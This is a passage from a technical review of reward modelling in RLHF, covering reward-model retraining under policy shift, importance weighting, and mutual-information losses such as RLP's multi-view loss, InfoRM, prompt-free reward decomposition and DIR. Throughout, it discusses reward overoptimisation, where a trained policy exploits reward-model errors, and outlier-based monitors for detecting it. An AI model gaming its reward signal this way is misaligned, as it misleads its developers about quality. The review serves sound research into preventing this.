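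Dou and colleagues trained Llama 2 policies with 7 billion parameters over several rounds, adapting the reward model to the latest policy's outputs each time. They compared each round with the starting model on 100 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. On prompts about helpfulness, the policy won 39, 62, 73 and 67 comparisons in rounds one to four. On summaries, it reached 78 wins in round four and fell to 72 in round five. Results from human judges rose and fell similarly. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward still rose while the win rate fell, the usual sign of overoptimisation.

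The best MetaRM policy won 65 comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 5 on helpfulness, and it won 62 and lost 31 on summaries. However, the MetaRM policies had gone through three or four rounds of training, and the researchers had picked the best round. The comparison does not show how PPO would have done with the same number of rounds and a reward model retrained in the ordinary way.

On held-out pairs from the original preference data, MetaRM was about as accurate as ordinary training. On the policy's new outputs, Dou and colleagues measured only the spread of the scores, which increased. They did not check whether higher-scoring responses were better, so the central claim about shifted responses rests on the win rates.

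*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another way to adapt a reward model without new labels. Its method, DIAL, treats the labelled pairs as one domain and the current policy's responses as another, and keeps adapting the reward model to the second domain during PPO. With DIAL, the policy's true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on a separate evaluation set.

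### Importance weighting

Ackermann and colleagues' own method uses neither new labels nor new responses. It goes back to the original pairs and gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

w = π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x) / ( π₀(y⁺|x) · π₀(y⁻|x) ),

or the current policy's probability of writing both responses divided by the starting policy's. If the current policy writes each of the two responses three times as often as the starting policy did, the pair counts nine times as much.

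Weighting the Bradley–Terry loss is a standard correction for distribution shift, and it has a guarantee that the other methods lack. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the reward model that best fits human preferences on the current policy's responses. The amount of data needed depends on the largest weight, because the proven upper bound on the error is proportional to it.

For text, the largest weight can be enormous. If the current policy makes every word of two 50-word responses 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 14,000, and a few such pairs would dominate the loss. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns 14,000 into 1.01. This keeps training stable but makes the weights nearly equal, so the weighted loss is almost the same as the ordinary one.

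The method still did better than reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model in all six settings they tried. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples, for up to three rounds. With Pythia 1B on summaries, the average win rate over three runs rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. On chatbot instructions, the gains were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

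They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the start of each round, which lets the policy move further from the original one. This mattered in single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone, with the original reward model, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained over three rounds. Weakening the ordinary penalty did not help as much. The other 4.2 points may come from the weights, from chance, or from replacing the reward model each round. Replacing it could help because a policy cannot keep exploiting an error that the next reward model does not share.

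Ackermann and colleagues did not run a test with all weights equal to one, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting. In a separate set of runs, they varied the power from 0.001 to 0.03. Win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.3%, compared with 64.4% for PPO, and stronger weighting brought no clear benefit.

The principle worked in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where they could use the full weights. The reward model's accuracy on samples from the current policy fell as the policy moved away from the starting point, and retraining with the weights raised it again. For language models, they report win rates and gold scores but not this accuracy.

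Even with full weights, the method can only reuse responses already in the dataset. If the starting policy never wrote a certain kind of answer, the dataset has no pairs with that kind of answer to give more weight to, and people would have to label new pairs. The method also requires the probability of each response under the starting policy, so it can't use preference data from unknown models.

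## Mutual-information losses on unlabelled responses

One variant of Reward Learning on Policy (RLP) uses the policy's answers without ranking them. Lang and colleagues sample two answers to the same instruction and train the reward model to represent them alike, on the theory that their differences are superficial. The loss comes from research on images, where the two inputs might be photographs of one object from different angles. Two answers to one instruction can differ in more important ways, including quality.

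### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells about another. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ),

where the sum runs over every combination of values. The ratio compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were unrelated. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

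Suppose two judges each call half of all answers good, and they agree 90% of the time. Both say "good" on 45% of answers, both say "bad" on 45%, and each kind of disagreement occurs on 5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, each of the four combinations would occur on 25%. The mutual information between their verdicts is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), which is 0.76 − 0.23, or about 0.53 bits. Perfect agreement would give 1 bit and unrelated verdicts would give 0.

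Judges who agreed only 10% of the time would also share 0.53 bits, because one judge's verdict would predict the other's just as reliably, with the values reversed. Mutual information does not depend on which value means "good", so a loss built from it alone cannot teach a reward model which of two responses is better. Some other part of the training has to do that.

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, is a principle for choosing what a network's internal representation should keep. If x is the input, z the representation and y the target, z should keep as much information as possible about y and as little as possible about everything else in x. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, write the information that z holds about the input as a sum:

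I(x; z) = I(x; z | y) + I(y; z).

I(y; z) measures the information in z that predicts the target. I(x; z | y) measures the information z contains about the input beyond what the target provides, which the bottleneck is designed to remove. A network that relies on fewer irrelevant details should be less affected when those details change.

With labels, training can estimate how much of the information in a representation is useful for predicting the target and how much is not. Without labels, it cannot separate the two, and Federici and colleagues prove that no method can do so for every target. If one representation holds less information about the input than another, there is always some target that the larger one can predict but the smaller one cannot predict at all. Discarding information safely therefore requires an assumption about the target.

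### Deriving the multi-view loss

Mutual redundancy is the assumption that two views of the same thing, v₁ and v₂, each contain everything the other contains about the target y, so that I(y; v₁ | v₂) = 0 and I(y; v₂ | v₁) = 0. For example, two photographs of a cat from different sides both show a cat, so a detail found in only one of them, such as the camera angle, cannot be needed to name the animal.

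Under this assumption, the representation z₁ of the first view should keep what the views share and discard what is particular to the first. The loss for z₁ is

L₁ = I(z₁; v₁ | v₂) − λ₁ · I(v₂; z₁),

where I(z₁; v₁ | v₂) is the information particular to the first view, I(v₂; z₁) is the shared information, and λ₁ sets their relative weight. The loss for z₂ is the same with the views exchanged.

Neither quantity is easy to compute, so Federici and colleagues replace each with a bound:

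- The information particular to v₁ equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of z₁ given v₁ and its distribution given only v₂. The distribution given only v₂ is unknown. They use the distribution of z₂ given v₂ in its place, which can only make the average larger.
- The network computes z₂ from v₂, so z₂ cannot tell more about z₁ than v₂ does. The shared information I(v₂; z₁) is therefore at least I(z₁; z₂).

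Averaging the losses for the two views, inserting these bounds and rescaling gives the multi-view loss

L = −I(z₁; z₂) + β · D(z₁, z₂).

D is the symmetrised KL divergence, the average of the divergences in the two directions, and β = 2/(λ₁ + λ₂). The mutual-information term rewards information the representations share, and the KL term penalises any difference between them.

Federici and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made two views of each image by slightly shifting, turning and resizing it and corrupting 20% of its pixels, none of which should change the digit. They trained the network without labels, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its representations using either 10 labelled images or all 60,000. They compared the loss with InfoMax, which maximises the information a representation keeps about its own input, and with a two-view version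 of InfoMax that leaves out the KL term.

| Training loss | Information about the image | Information about the digit | Accuracy, 10 labels | Accuracy, 60,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 13.7 nats | 2.2 nats | 35.0% | 78.2% |
| Shared information only | 11.1 nats | 2.3 nats | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| Full multi-view loss | 2.4 nats | 2.1 nats | 97.1% | 97.8% |

Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes about 2.3 nats of information, so the full loss discarded almost everything except the digit's identity. The benefit was largest when labels were scarce, which is also when it would be most useful for a reward model.

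The results were more mixed when mutual redundancy held only approximately. One test used Flickr photographs as one view and their user-supplied tags as the other, but the tags often failed to indicate the photograph's category. A β of 1 greatly improved accuracy with few labels but slightly lowered it with all of them, and the best β on validation data was 0.001. Federici and colleagues think the violated assumption explains this, since a smaller β discards less information. In another test, which matched sketches to photographs, they made redundancy hold by pairing images from the same class. The result was good but not fully unsupervised, because the pairing used class labels.

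### Two sampled responses as two views

In the fourth of RLP's five steps, Lang and colleagues retrain the reward model on the policy's answers and add this loss. Each view is an instruction together with one of two answers the policy sampled for it. The reward model processes each view, and two small three-layer networks take the output of the model's final transformer layer as input. One outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution and the other its spread, and z is a sample from that distribution.

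For example, suppose z is a single number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.2 for one answer and 0.2 for the other. The KL divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance, or 0.5. The divergence is zero only when the two answers have identical distributions.

The mutual-information term needs an estimator, and Lang and colleagues use one from Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*. An extra network, the critic, receives two representations and outputs a number T, which should be high if they belong together and low if they do not. Here, a matched pair comes from two answers to one instruction and a mismatched pair from answers to different instructions. The Jensen–Shannon estimator is

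I_JS = −E_matched[ log(1 + e^(−T)) ] − E_mismatched[ log(1 + e^T) ],

where E is an average over pairs of the given kind. If T is always 0, the critic is guessing and I_JS is −1.39. If T is 2 for every matched pair and −2 for every mismatched one, I_JS rises to −0.25. The critic and the reward model train together to increase it.

I_JS is never positive, so its value can't be read as an amount of mutual information, which is never negative, in bits or nats. Hjelm and colleagues chose I_JS because they wanted to increase mutual information and did not need its exact value. They found I_JS more stable than an estimator based directly on the KL divergence, and it worked with few mismatched pairs.

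The retrained reward model minimises

L_BT + 0.5 · ( −I_JS(z₁; z₂) + D(z₁, z₂) ).

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled pairs, and the other terms use the policy's answers to the unlabelled instructions.

The KL term has a weight, β, of 1 relative to the mutual-information term. Federici and colleagues also used a β of 1 in their MNIST test, but raised it gradually from 0.001. Starting with a larger β caused the representation to collapse to the same output for every input, because the critic had not yet learned anything. Lang and colleagues don't describe a warm-up, but their labelled loss probably gives some protection against collapse, since a reward model cannot fit the labels if every input has the same representation.

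### Results with and without the KL term

On AlpacaFarm, the multi-view variant had a win rate of 49.1% with simulated annotators, compared with 46.8% for ordinary PPO. With human annotators, the win rates were 56.5% and 55.1%. On the 80 instructions of the Vicuna benchmark, the variant scored 61.3% and PPO scored 57.5%, a difference of three instructions.

Lang and colleagues also replaced the multi-view loss with three alternatives: InfoMax, the version without the KL term, and a contrastive loss, which brings the representations of matched answers together and separates those of unmatched answers.

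| Addition to the labelled loss | AlpacaFarm win rate | LLMBar win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| InfoMax | 44.4% | 46.5% |
| Shared information only | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| Contrastive loss | 48.2% | 46.5% |
| Full multi-view loss | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Synthetic preferences, no multi-view loss | 50.2% | 50.5% |

A mutual-information loss on unlabelled answers is not helpful in itself, since InfoMax did worse than adding no such loss. Most of the full loss's 4.7-point lead over InfoMax on AlpacaFarm does not come from removing superficial information, although Lang and colleagues cite the lead as evidence that such removal works. The version with shared information only, which does not remove superficial information, already leads InfoMax by 3.7 points. Adding the KL term, which does remove it, gained another 1.0 point, or about eight of the 805 instructions. On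 LLMBar, it gained one instruction out of 100.

These differences are all small compared with the likely noise. A win rate near 50% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and every variant appears to have had only one training run. As with the synthetic preferences, the comparison also lacks a policy trained against a second reward model that was itself trained without the new loss, which would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of retraining. The missing control also matters for the InfoMax result, because its 2.4-point deficit is against a PPO policy from another laboratory.

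The three mutual-information losses rank in the same order here as on MNIST, which gives some support to the theory, but the sizes of the gaps between them are very different. With ten labels, the full loss beat the version without the KL term by 43 points on MNIST and by 1 point here.

Lang and colleagues also tested the policies on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the multi-view variant scored 37.6%, the synthetic-preference variant 37.3% and PPO 36.9%. This at least suggests that the new loss did not reduce the policy's knowledge.

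They did not measure whether the reward model had become less sensitive to superficial features such as length or formatting. In the one example they print from each policy, PPO's answer to a question about organising clothes was a paragraph, while the policy trained with the multi-view loss produced a bulleted list. A single example is weak evidence, but the loss should have made the reward model less sensitive to features like formatting.

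### Whether two answers are equivalent

Lang and colleagues assume that two answers to the same instruction contain the same task-relevant information. But a reward model's task is to judge how good an answer is, and two answers to the same instruction can differ in quality. RLP's labelled pairs also consist of two sampled answers to one instruction, with a label showing which is better. The synthetic-preference variant likewise ranks answers that the multi-view variant treats as equivalent.

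The policy samples its answers independently, so given the instruction, one answer provides no further information about the other. Both views also contain the instruction word for word, so the information they share is exactly the instruction. In theory, a representation that encodes the instruction and ignores the answer is therefore ideal for the multi-view loss, because the critic can match every pair and the KL term is zero. But a score computed from that representation would be the same for both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula would give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

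Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* that a representation keeping only what the two views share loses exactly I(v₁; T | v₂), where T is the information a task requires. This quantity is the part of T that the first view contains and the second does not, and it is zero under mutual redundancy.

Suppose a policy's answers are always good on 40% of instructions, always bad on another 40%, and good half the time on the remaining 20%. Two answers to the same instruction then match in quality 90% of the time. Whether an answer is good is 1 bit of information, and the instruction alone provides 0.8 bits of it. A representation limited to shared information keeps those 0.8 bits and loses the other 0.2. But the 0.8 bits are the same for both answers, so all the information that could rank them is in the 0.2 bits lost.

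*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) argues that two views should share all the information relevant to the task and nothing else. Sharing too little leaves out something the task needs, and sharing too much adds noise. Two sampled answers have both faults when the task is ranking, because they share the whole instruction but not the difference in quality.

The best reply is that the multi-view loss is always combined with the labelled loss, which falls only if the reward model distinguishes better answers from worse ones. The model should therefore preserve any difference that affects the labels, but it can discard others, such as the choice between two synonyms. The win rates are consistent with this, since a reward model that could no longer tell better answers from worse ones would be unlikely to have produced a better policy than PPO's.

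Information about quality can easily survive the loss under this design. The reward head is normally a linear layer on the transformer's output, and Lang and colleagues do not say that they moved it to z. If it stayed there, the small networks can leave quality out of z while the transformer's output retains it. Even if quality does reach z, the transformer can shrink the gap between the means. In the earlier example, reducing that gap from 1 to 0.1 cuts the KL term from 0.5 to 0.005, and a linear reward head can scale the small difference back up. Superficial features such as length and formatting may survive in the same ways.

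The reply is weakest under policy-induced shift, which is what RLP is meant to address. The labelled pairs come from the starting policy, so they protect the differences that mattered in that policy's answers. If the trained policy starts inventing sources in some of its answers and no labelled pair shows this fault, the multi-view loss pushes the reward model to ignore it, and the labelled loss does not counteract that. If nearly every answer has the fault, it carries almost no mutual information, so the multi-view loss neither preserves nor removes it.

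The loss might also help for a reason its designers don't give. To match answers to the same instruction, the reward model has to keep information about the instruction in its final layer. This could be valuable, because LeVine and colleagues found that their reward model scored summaries largely without using the text being summarised. Keeping that information would also explain why the version with only shared information already beat PPO on AlpacaFarm. The idea is speculative, because nobody has tested it on RLP.

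The most direct test of the objection would be to have people label pairs of the trained policy's answers and measure the retrained reward model's accuracy on them as the weight of the multi-view loss rises from zero. If the objection is right, accuracy should fall first on pairs that differ in ways the old labels did not cover. Comparing a simple classifier trained to predict the better answer from z with one trained on the transformer's output would show where any information was lost.

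Another test would use two versions of the same answer as the views, such as the original and a careful paraphrase, or the same text with different formatting. Federici and colleagues show that mutual redundancy holds when both views come from altering one input in ways that leave its label unchanged. If paraphrases worked better than separately sampled answers, that would suggest the present views discard too much information. But paraphrases would cover less of the variation in the policy's outputs, and paraphrasing can change how good an answer is.

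Wang and colleagues instead propose adding a reward for keeping information about each input, for example by reconstructing it. This improved several contrastive methods on images. In Lang and colleagues' ablation, a reward of that kind did badly when it replaced the multi-view loss, but they did not test the two together.

### What the estimators measure

Even with suitable views, it is hard to measure how much mutual information a network preserves, because it has to be estimated from samples. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) showed that common estimators are either biased or very noisy when the true value is large. One of them, InfoNCE, trains a critic to identify an item's true partner among K candidates. Its estimate cannot exceed log K, so with 128 candidates it is at most 4.85 nats, however much information the variables share.

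The mutual information in RLP's data easily exceeds this limit. If its 20,000 unlabelled instructions are all different, two answers to the same instruction share log 20,000, or 9.9 nats, of information. InfoNCE would need at least 20,000 candidates to give an estimate that high.

Other estimators have no such ceiling but can be extremely noisy. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that even with a perfect critic, the variance of one widely used estimator is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of mismatched samples. For 9.9 nats and 128 samples, the variance is at least about 156, so the standard deviation is more than 12 nats, which is larger than the true mutual information.

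Song and Ermon also tested whether estimators satisfy basic properties of mutual information. Estimates should be zero for independent variables, processing the data further should not increase them, and two independent copies of a pair should give twice the value of one. No estimator passed every test on images. Critic-based estimators mostly failed the doubling test, and when the images shared a lot of information, their estimate for two copies was about the same as for one.

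A better estimator cannot fully solve the problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that, whatever the distribution, gives a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time. With N samples, where N is at least 50, that bound will almost always be at most 2 log N + 5 nats. For 20,000 samples, this is about 25 nats, or 36 bits. If a long instruction is drawn from everything people might ask, two answers to it could share hundreds of bits, and no such method could confirm it. Estimators without a guarantee can still be useful, and methods that assume more about the data can do better, but *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) still calls the general problem notoriously challenging.

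These limits matter less for training than for measurement, because an estimate that is wrong by a constant factor can still give a useful training signal. The Jensen–Shannon estimator also avoids the worst of the noise, since it is an ordinary classification loss. In RLP, though, the classification is probably too easy. The critic can distinguish an answer about Charles II from one about fruit salad by topic, and each view also contains its instruction. Once the critic separates nearly all the pairs, I_JS is close to its maximum of zero and gives the reward model little further signal. Most of the remaining training signal then comes from the KL term, which makes the two answers look alike.

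It is also doubtful that losses of this kind work by increasing mutual information. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) used the top and bottom halves of digit images as views and trained encoders that were invertible by design. An invertible encoder loses no information, so the true mutual information between the halves stayed constant during training. The estimated value still rose, as did the accuracy of a simple classifier on the representations. They also built an invertible encoder whose representations gave the classifier lower accuracy than raw pixels did, despite preserving the same information.

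In further tests, Tschannen and colleagues found that simple critics gave looser estimates of mutual information but better representations than powerful ones, and that the encoder's architecture affected the results more than the choice of estimator. They conclude that the success of these methods depends heavily on such design choices and only loosely on mutual information. RLP's ablation used one architecture and one backbone, so a different critic or different small networks might change its ranking of the losses.

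The multi-view loss has continued to influence work outside reward modelling. *No Data Wasted* (2025) uses a similar loss term to combine several views of the same object when some views and some labels are missing. It relies on the same redundancy assumption, which is more natural for separate measurements of one object than for two attempts at an answer. InfoRM, a reward model that applies the information bottleneck to labelled preferences, does not need the assumption because its labels indicate which information to keep.

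## Mutual-information terms in labelled preference training

InfoRM and several later methods are fully supervised. They train on labelled preference pairs, as an ordinary reward model does, and add a mutual-information term that limits which features of those pairs the model can use. Their results can therefore show that a reward model generalises better from the same labels, but not that labels are unnecessary.

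### InfoRM's latent layer

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, placed a narrow "latent" layer between the backbone and the score. If X is the text of a preference pair, S is what the latent layer keeps of it and Y is the label, the aim is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y).

This is the information bottleneck with the preference label as its target. Neither term is easy to compute, so the researchers replace each with a bound:

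- A small network, the decoder, predicts the label from S. It can only predict well if S holds information about the label, so the average log-probability it gives to the correct label, plus a constant, is a lower bound on I(S; Y). For preference pairs, this log-probability is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed.
- I(X; S | Y) is part of I(X; S), so it cannot be larger. I(X; S) in turn cannot exceed the average KL divergence between the distribution of S for a given text and any fixed distribution. The researchers chose a Gaussian centred on zero as the fixed distribution.

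Training therefore minimises

L_BT + β · ( KL[ p(s|x, y⁺) ‖ N(0, 1) ] + KL[ p(s|x, y⁻) ‖ N(0, 1) ] ).

As in the multi-view loss, each number in the latent layer is sampled from a Gaussian, here with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The decoder turns the sampled numbers into a score. The KL divergence of each Gaussian from a standard Gaussian is ½(μ² + τ² − 1 − log τ²). When μ = 0 and τ = 1, the divergence is zero and the number is pure noise.

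Suppose one latent number has a mean of 1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, with τ = 1 for both. Each response adds 0.5 to the penalty, so with β = 0.1 the pair adds 0.1 to the loss. Encoding the feature this strongly lowers the total loss only if it reduces the Bradley–Terry loss by more than 0.1. Shrinking the means to 0.1 and −0.1 would cut the penalty's contribution to 0.001, but the noise would then be much larger than the difference between the means. Information can affect the score only by passing through the latent layer, whereas in Lang and colleagues' design it might bypass that layer.

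The second bound penalizes useful and useless features alike, because I(X; S) includes the information that predicts the label. The bottleneck keeps features that predict the training labels well relative to the information they add to S. Like Duan and colleagues' sparse model, it can remove details that fit only a few pairs by chance, but it has no direct way to remove a cue, such as length, that predicts the labels throughout the dataset.

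### How InfoRM performed

Miao, Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label 20,000 pairs, and made a noisy version of the data by flipping a quarter of the labels. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. With ordinary reward models, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score rose, and the noisy labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. InfoRM was also more robust when the reinforcement-learning prompts came from Flan, a collection not used to train the reward model.

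The InfoRM researchers then trained on Anthropic's human preference data and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with an ordinary policy trained without a KL penalty and lost 12.0%. Against an ordinary policy with the penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. InfoRM policies also produced shorter answers on about a dozen datasets. The researchers take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length, but less overoptimisation of any kind could also shorten answers.

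*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, an extension by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), tested accuracy directly. The table gives InfoRM's gain over an ordinary reward model in percentage points. The last column averages the two in-distribution tests.

| Backbone | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +3.8 | +1.2 | +6.2 | +2.6 | +0.2 |
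| Llama 3 8B | +2.2 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | +2.1 | +0.4 | +2.5 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +2.6 | −0.4 |

InfoRM was more accurate in all 16 comparisons on shifted data, by an average of 2.0 points, and about equally accurate on familiar data. We would expect this pattern if the bottleneck removes features that fit only the training set. The gains were smallest on RM-Bench, which tests for a preference for style over content. This is consistent with the concern that the penalty does not remove cues that predict the labels.

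The results from trained policies depend on the baseline. InfoRM easily beat ordinary reward models used without a KL penalty, but most developers use one. With Llama 3 and Qwen, the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty beat plain InfoRM on both sets of safety prompts. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts with Qwen, for example, InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%. The main tables do not compare the two reward models under the same KL penalty, a comparison that would isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

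### Outliers as a warning of overoptimisation

Miao and colleagues noticed that overoptimised responses tended to lie far from the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's latent layer. They identified overoptimised responses by giving GPT-4 a list of common faults, including excessive caution, straying from the request, and repetition. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal activations did not reliably indicate these faults.

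Their first indicator, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the trained policy's responses into clusters in the latent layer. It measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting policy, multiplies that distance by the cluster's size, and sums the results. If 80 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 20 form another at a distance of 3, the index is 8 + 60 = 68. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. A developer could use such a jump as a signal to stop training.

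The 2025 extension replaces this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the starting policy's responses vary in each direction:

D(s) = √( (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m) ),

where m and C are the mean and covariance of those responses in the latent layer. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, moving one unit gives a distance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

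If the starting responses follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each new response has a p-value. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. With 128 latent numbers, the size that worked best in the 2024 tests, D² averages 128 for ordinary responses, and a p-value below 0.01 requires a D² above about 168. MOP should then be about 1% before training and rise as outliers appear. However, Miao and colleagues discard extreme starting responses so that the rest look more Gaussian, which can make ordinary responses seem more unusual than they are. MOP is therefore more useful for tracking one run than for estimating how many responses are bad.

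Unlike the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance can mark a response as unfamiliar even if its reward is high. But it can detect only changes that the latent layer represents, so it may miss a new fault, such as invented sources, that appears in no labelled pair. It could also mark an unusually good answer as an outlier when the answer isn't overoptimised. GPT-4's list of faults covers conspicuous failures better than plausible false claims.

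The extension also adds a penalty called IBL, which reduces the reward during training by a multiple of the distance. Unlike a KL penalty, IBL allows new wording as long as the latent numbers stay in the usual range. With IBL, InfoRM beat the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty on all four test sets and all four backbones. With Llama 3 on helpfulness prompts, IBL also beat a KL penalty applied to InfoRM, winning 62.4% and losing 16.8%. Policies trained with IBL also had low MOP values, but this is weak evidence of quality because IBL penalises the same distance that MOP measures.

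### Separating the prompt from the response

Another weakness of ordinary training is that the Bradley–Terry loss can fall even if the reward model ignores the prompt. Most pairs in a dataset contain responses that appear nowhere else, so a model can learn that one response beats another without learning how that depends on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a strong public reward model by replacing each prompt with random ones from the same dataset. The score gaps between the two responses stayed centred on their original values, in line with LeVine and colleagues' findings on summaries.

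Mao and colleagues split the score into two parts,

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y),

where r₂ is the prompt-free reward and r₁ the prompt-related reward. Many such splits are possible, so they add two conditions based on mutual information. The preferences implied by r₁ must tell nothing about the preferences the model would have if the prompt were hidden, and those implied by r₂ must contain nothing beyond those hidden-prompt preferences. Setting one part to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity would satisfy both conditions, because a constant carries no information. They rule this out by also maximising the entropy of the preferences implied by r₁.

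They prove that the best solution has a simple form. For two responses, let Δr(x) be the model's score gap under prompt x. The prompt-free gap is the number Δ₂ for which

average over prompts of σ( Δr(x) − Δ₂ ) = ½.

After the prompt-free gap is subtracted, the model should have no overall preference between the responses until it is given the prompt. The average falls steadily as Δ₂ rises, so a program can find Δ₂ by bisection, without training another model.

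Suppose one response is a polished paragraph about the first ascent of Mount Everest in 1953 and the other is "8,849 metres". When the prompt asks when people first climbed Everest, the paragraph scores 3 points higher. When the prompt asks how tall Everest is, the paragraph still scores 1 point higher, so the reward model prefers the irrelevant paragraph with 73% confidence. If the two prompts have equal weight, Δ₂ is 2, because subtracting 2 leaves prompt-related gaps of +1 and −1, and σ(1) and σ(−1) average to one half. These gaps favour the correct response to each question. The model has learned something about relevance, but on the second prompt its general preference for the polished paragraph outweighs it.

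Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two responses, and the split of the score gap depends on these weights. If only the original prompt has any real weight, Δ₂ equals the whole gap and the prompt-related part is zero. This happens with many detailed answers, because they fit only one prompt. The split is most informative when the weights are spread across several prompts.

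The method uses the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs to train on first. In each batch, it computes the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, sorts the pairs into a low group and a high group, and updates the model only on the low group. In the Everest example, the pair with the height question has a prompt-free gap of −2 because the preferred response is the short one. Training on it either reduces the bias towards polish or makes the model use the prompt more. The pair with the ascent question has a gap of +2, and training on it could strengthen the bias. The method returns pairs in the high group to the pool, where they can be selected again a limited number of times.

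In one test, 80% of the preferred responses were the longer ones. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%, using a 1-billion-parameter backbone. In another test, the researchers added copies of half the pairs with the labels reversed and a request for the longest or shortest possible answer, which made the reversed labels correct. With these added pairs, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 52.0% to 46.4%, while the new method reached 51.6%. This is good evidence that the method helps a reward model take account of the prompt.

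With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the method raised average RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82% on Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% on Mistral 7B. A competing method that adds constructed prompt-response pairs reached 77% and 70%. The baseline may be weak, since He and colleagues' Llama 3 8B model scored 86.2% with about 700,000 public pairs. However, their model compared both responses at once. In best-of-32 sampling, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

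A reward model can be right to prefer one response to another regardless of the prompt, since incoherent or threatening text is a bad answer to almost any question. Postponing pairs is less drastic than removing the prompt-free reward, and the RewardBench results suggest that the model still learned to judge general quality. Mao and colleagues also warn that the true score may not be the sum of a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, so they do not use the prompt-related part alone as a reward.

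### DIR and named biases

Neither InfoRM nor the prompt-free split requires a list of biases. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, argue that this is why a general bottleneck cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias. Their method, DIR, takes a named attribute b, such as which response is longer, and aims to maximise

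I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; b).

The first term needs a lower bound because training should increase it. The information is at least the entropy of the label minus the average prediction loss (the Barber–Agakov bound). If the two responses are listed in random order, the label's entropy is 0.69 nats, so an average Bradley–Terry loss of 0.50 implies at least 0.19 nats of information. The entropy does not depend on the model, so maximising the bound is the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

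The second term needs an upper bound, because training should reduce it. DIR takes the difference h between the backbone's final activations for the two responses and trains a small classifier q to predict b from h. The contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) is

I_CLUB = E_matched[ log q(b|h) ] − E_mismatched[ log q(b|h) ].

A matched example has the true value of b for that pair, and a mismatched one has a value taken from another pair. If h contains no information about length, q does equally well on both and the bound is zero. The score is computed from the same activations, so it cannot contain more information about b than they do. In each batch, DIR first updates the classifier to detect the bias, then updates the reward model to lower the Bradley–Terry loss and make the bias harder to detect.

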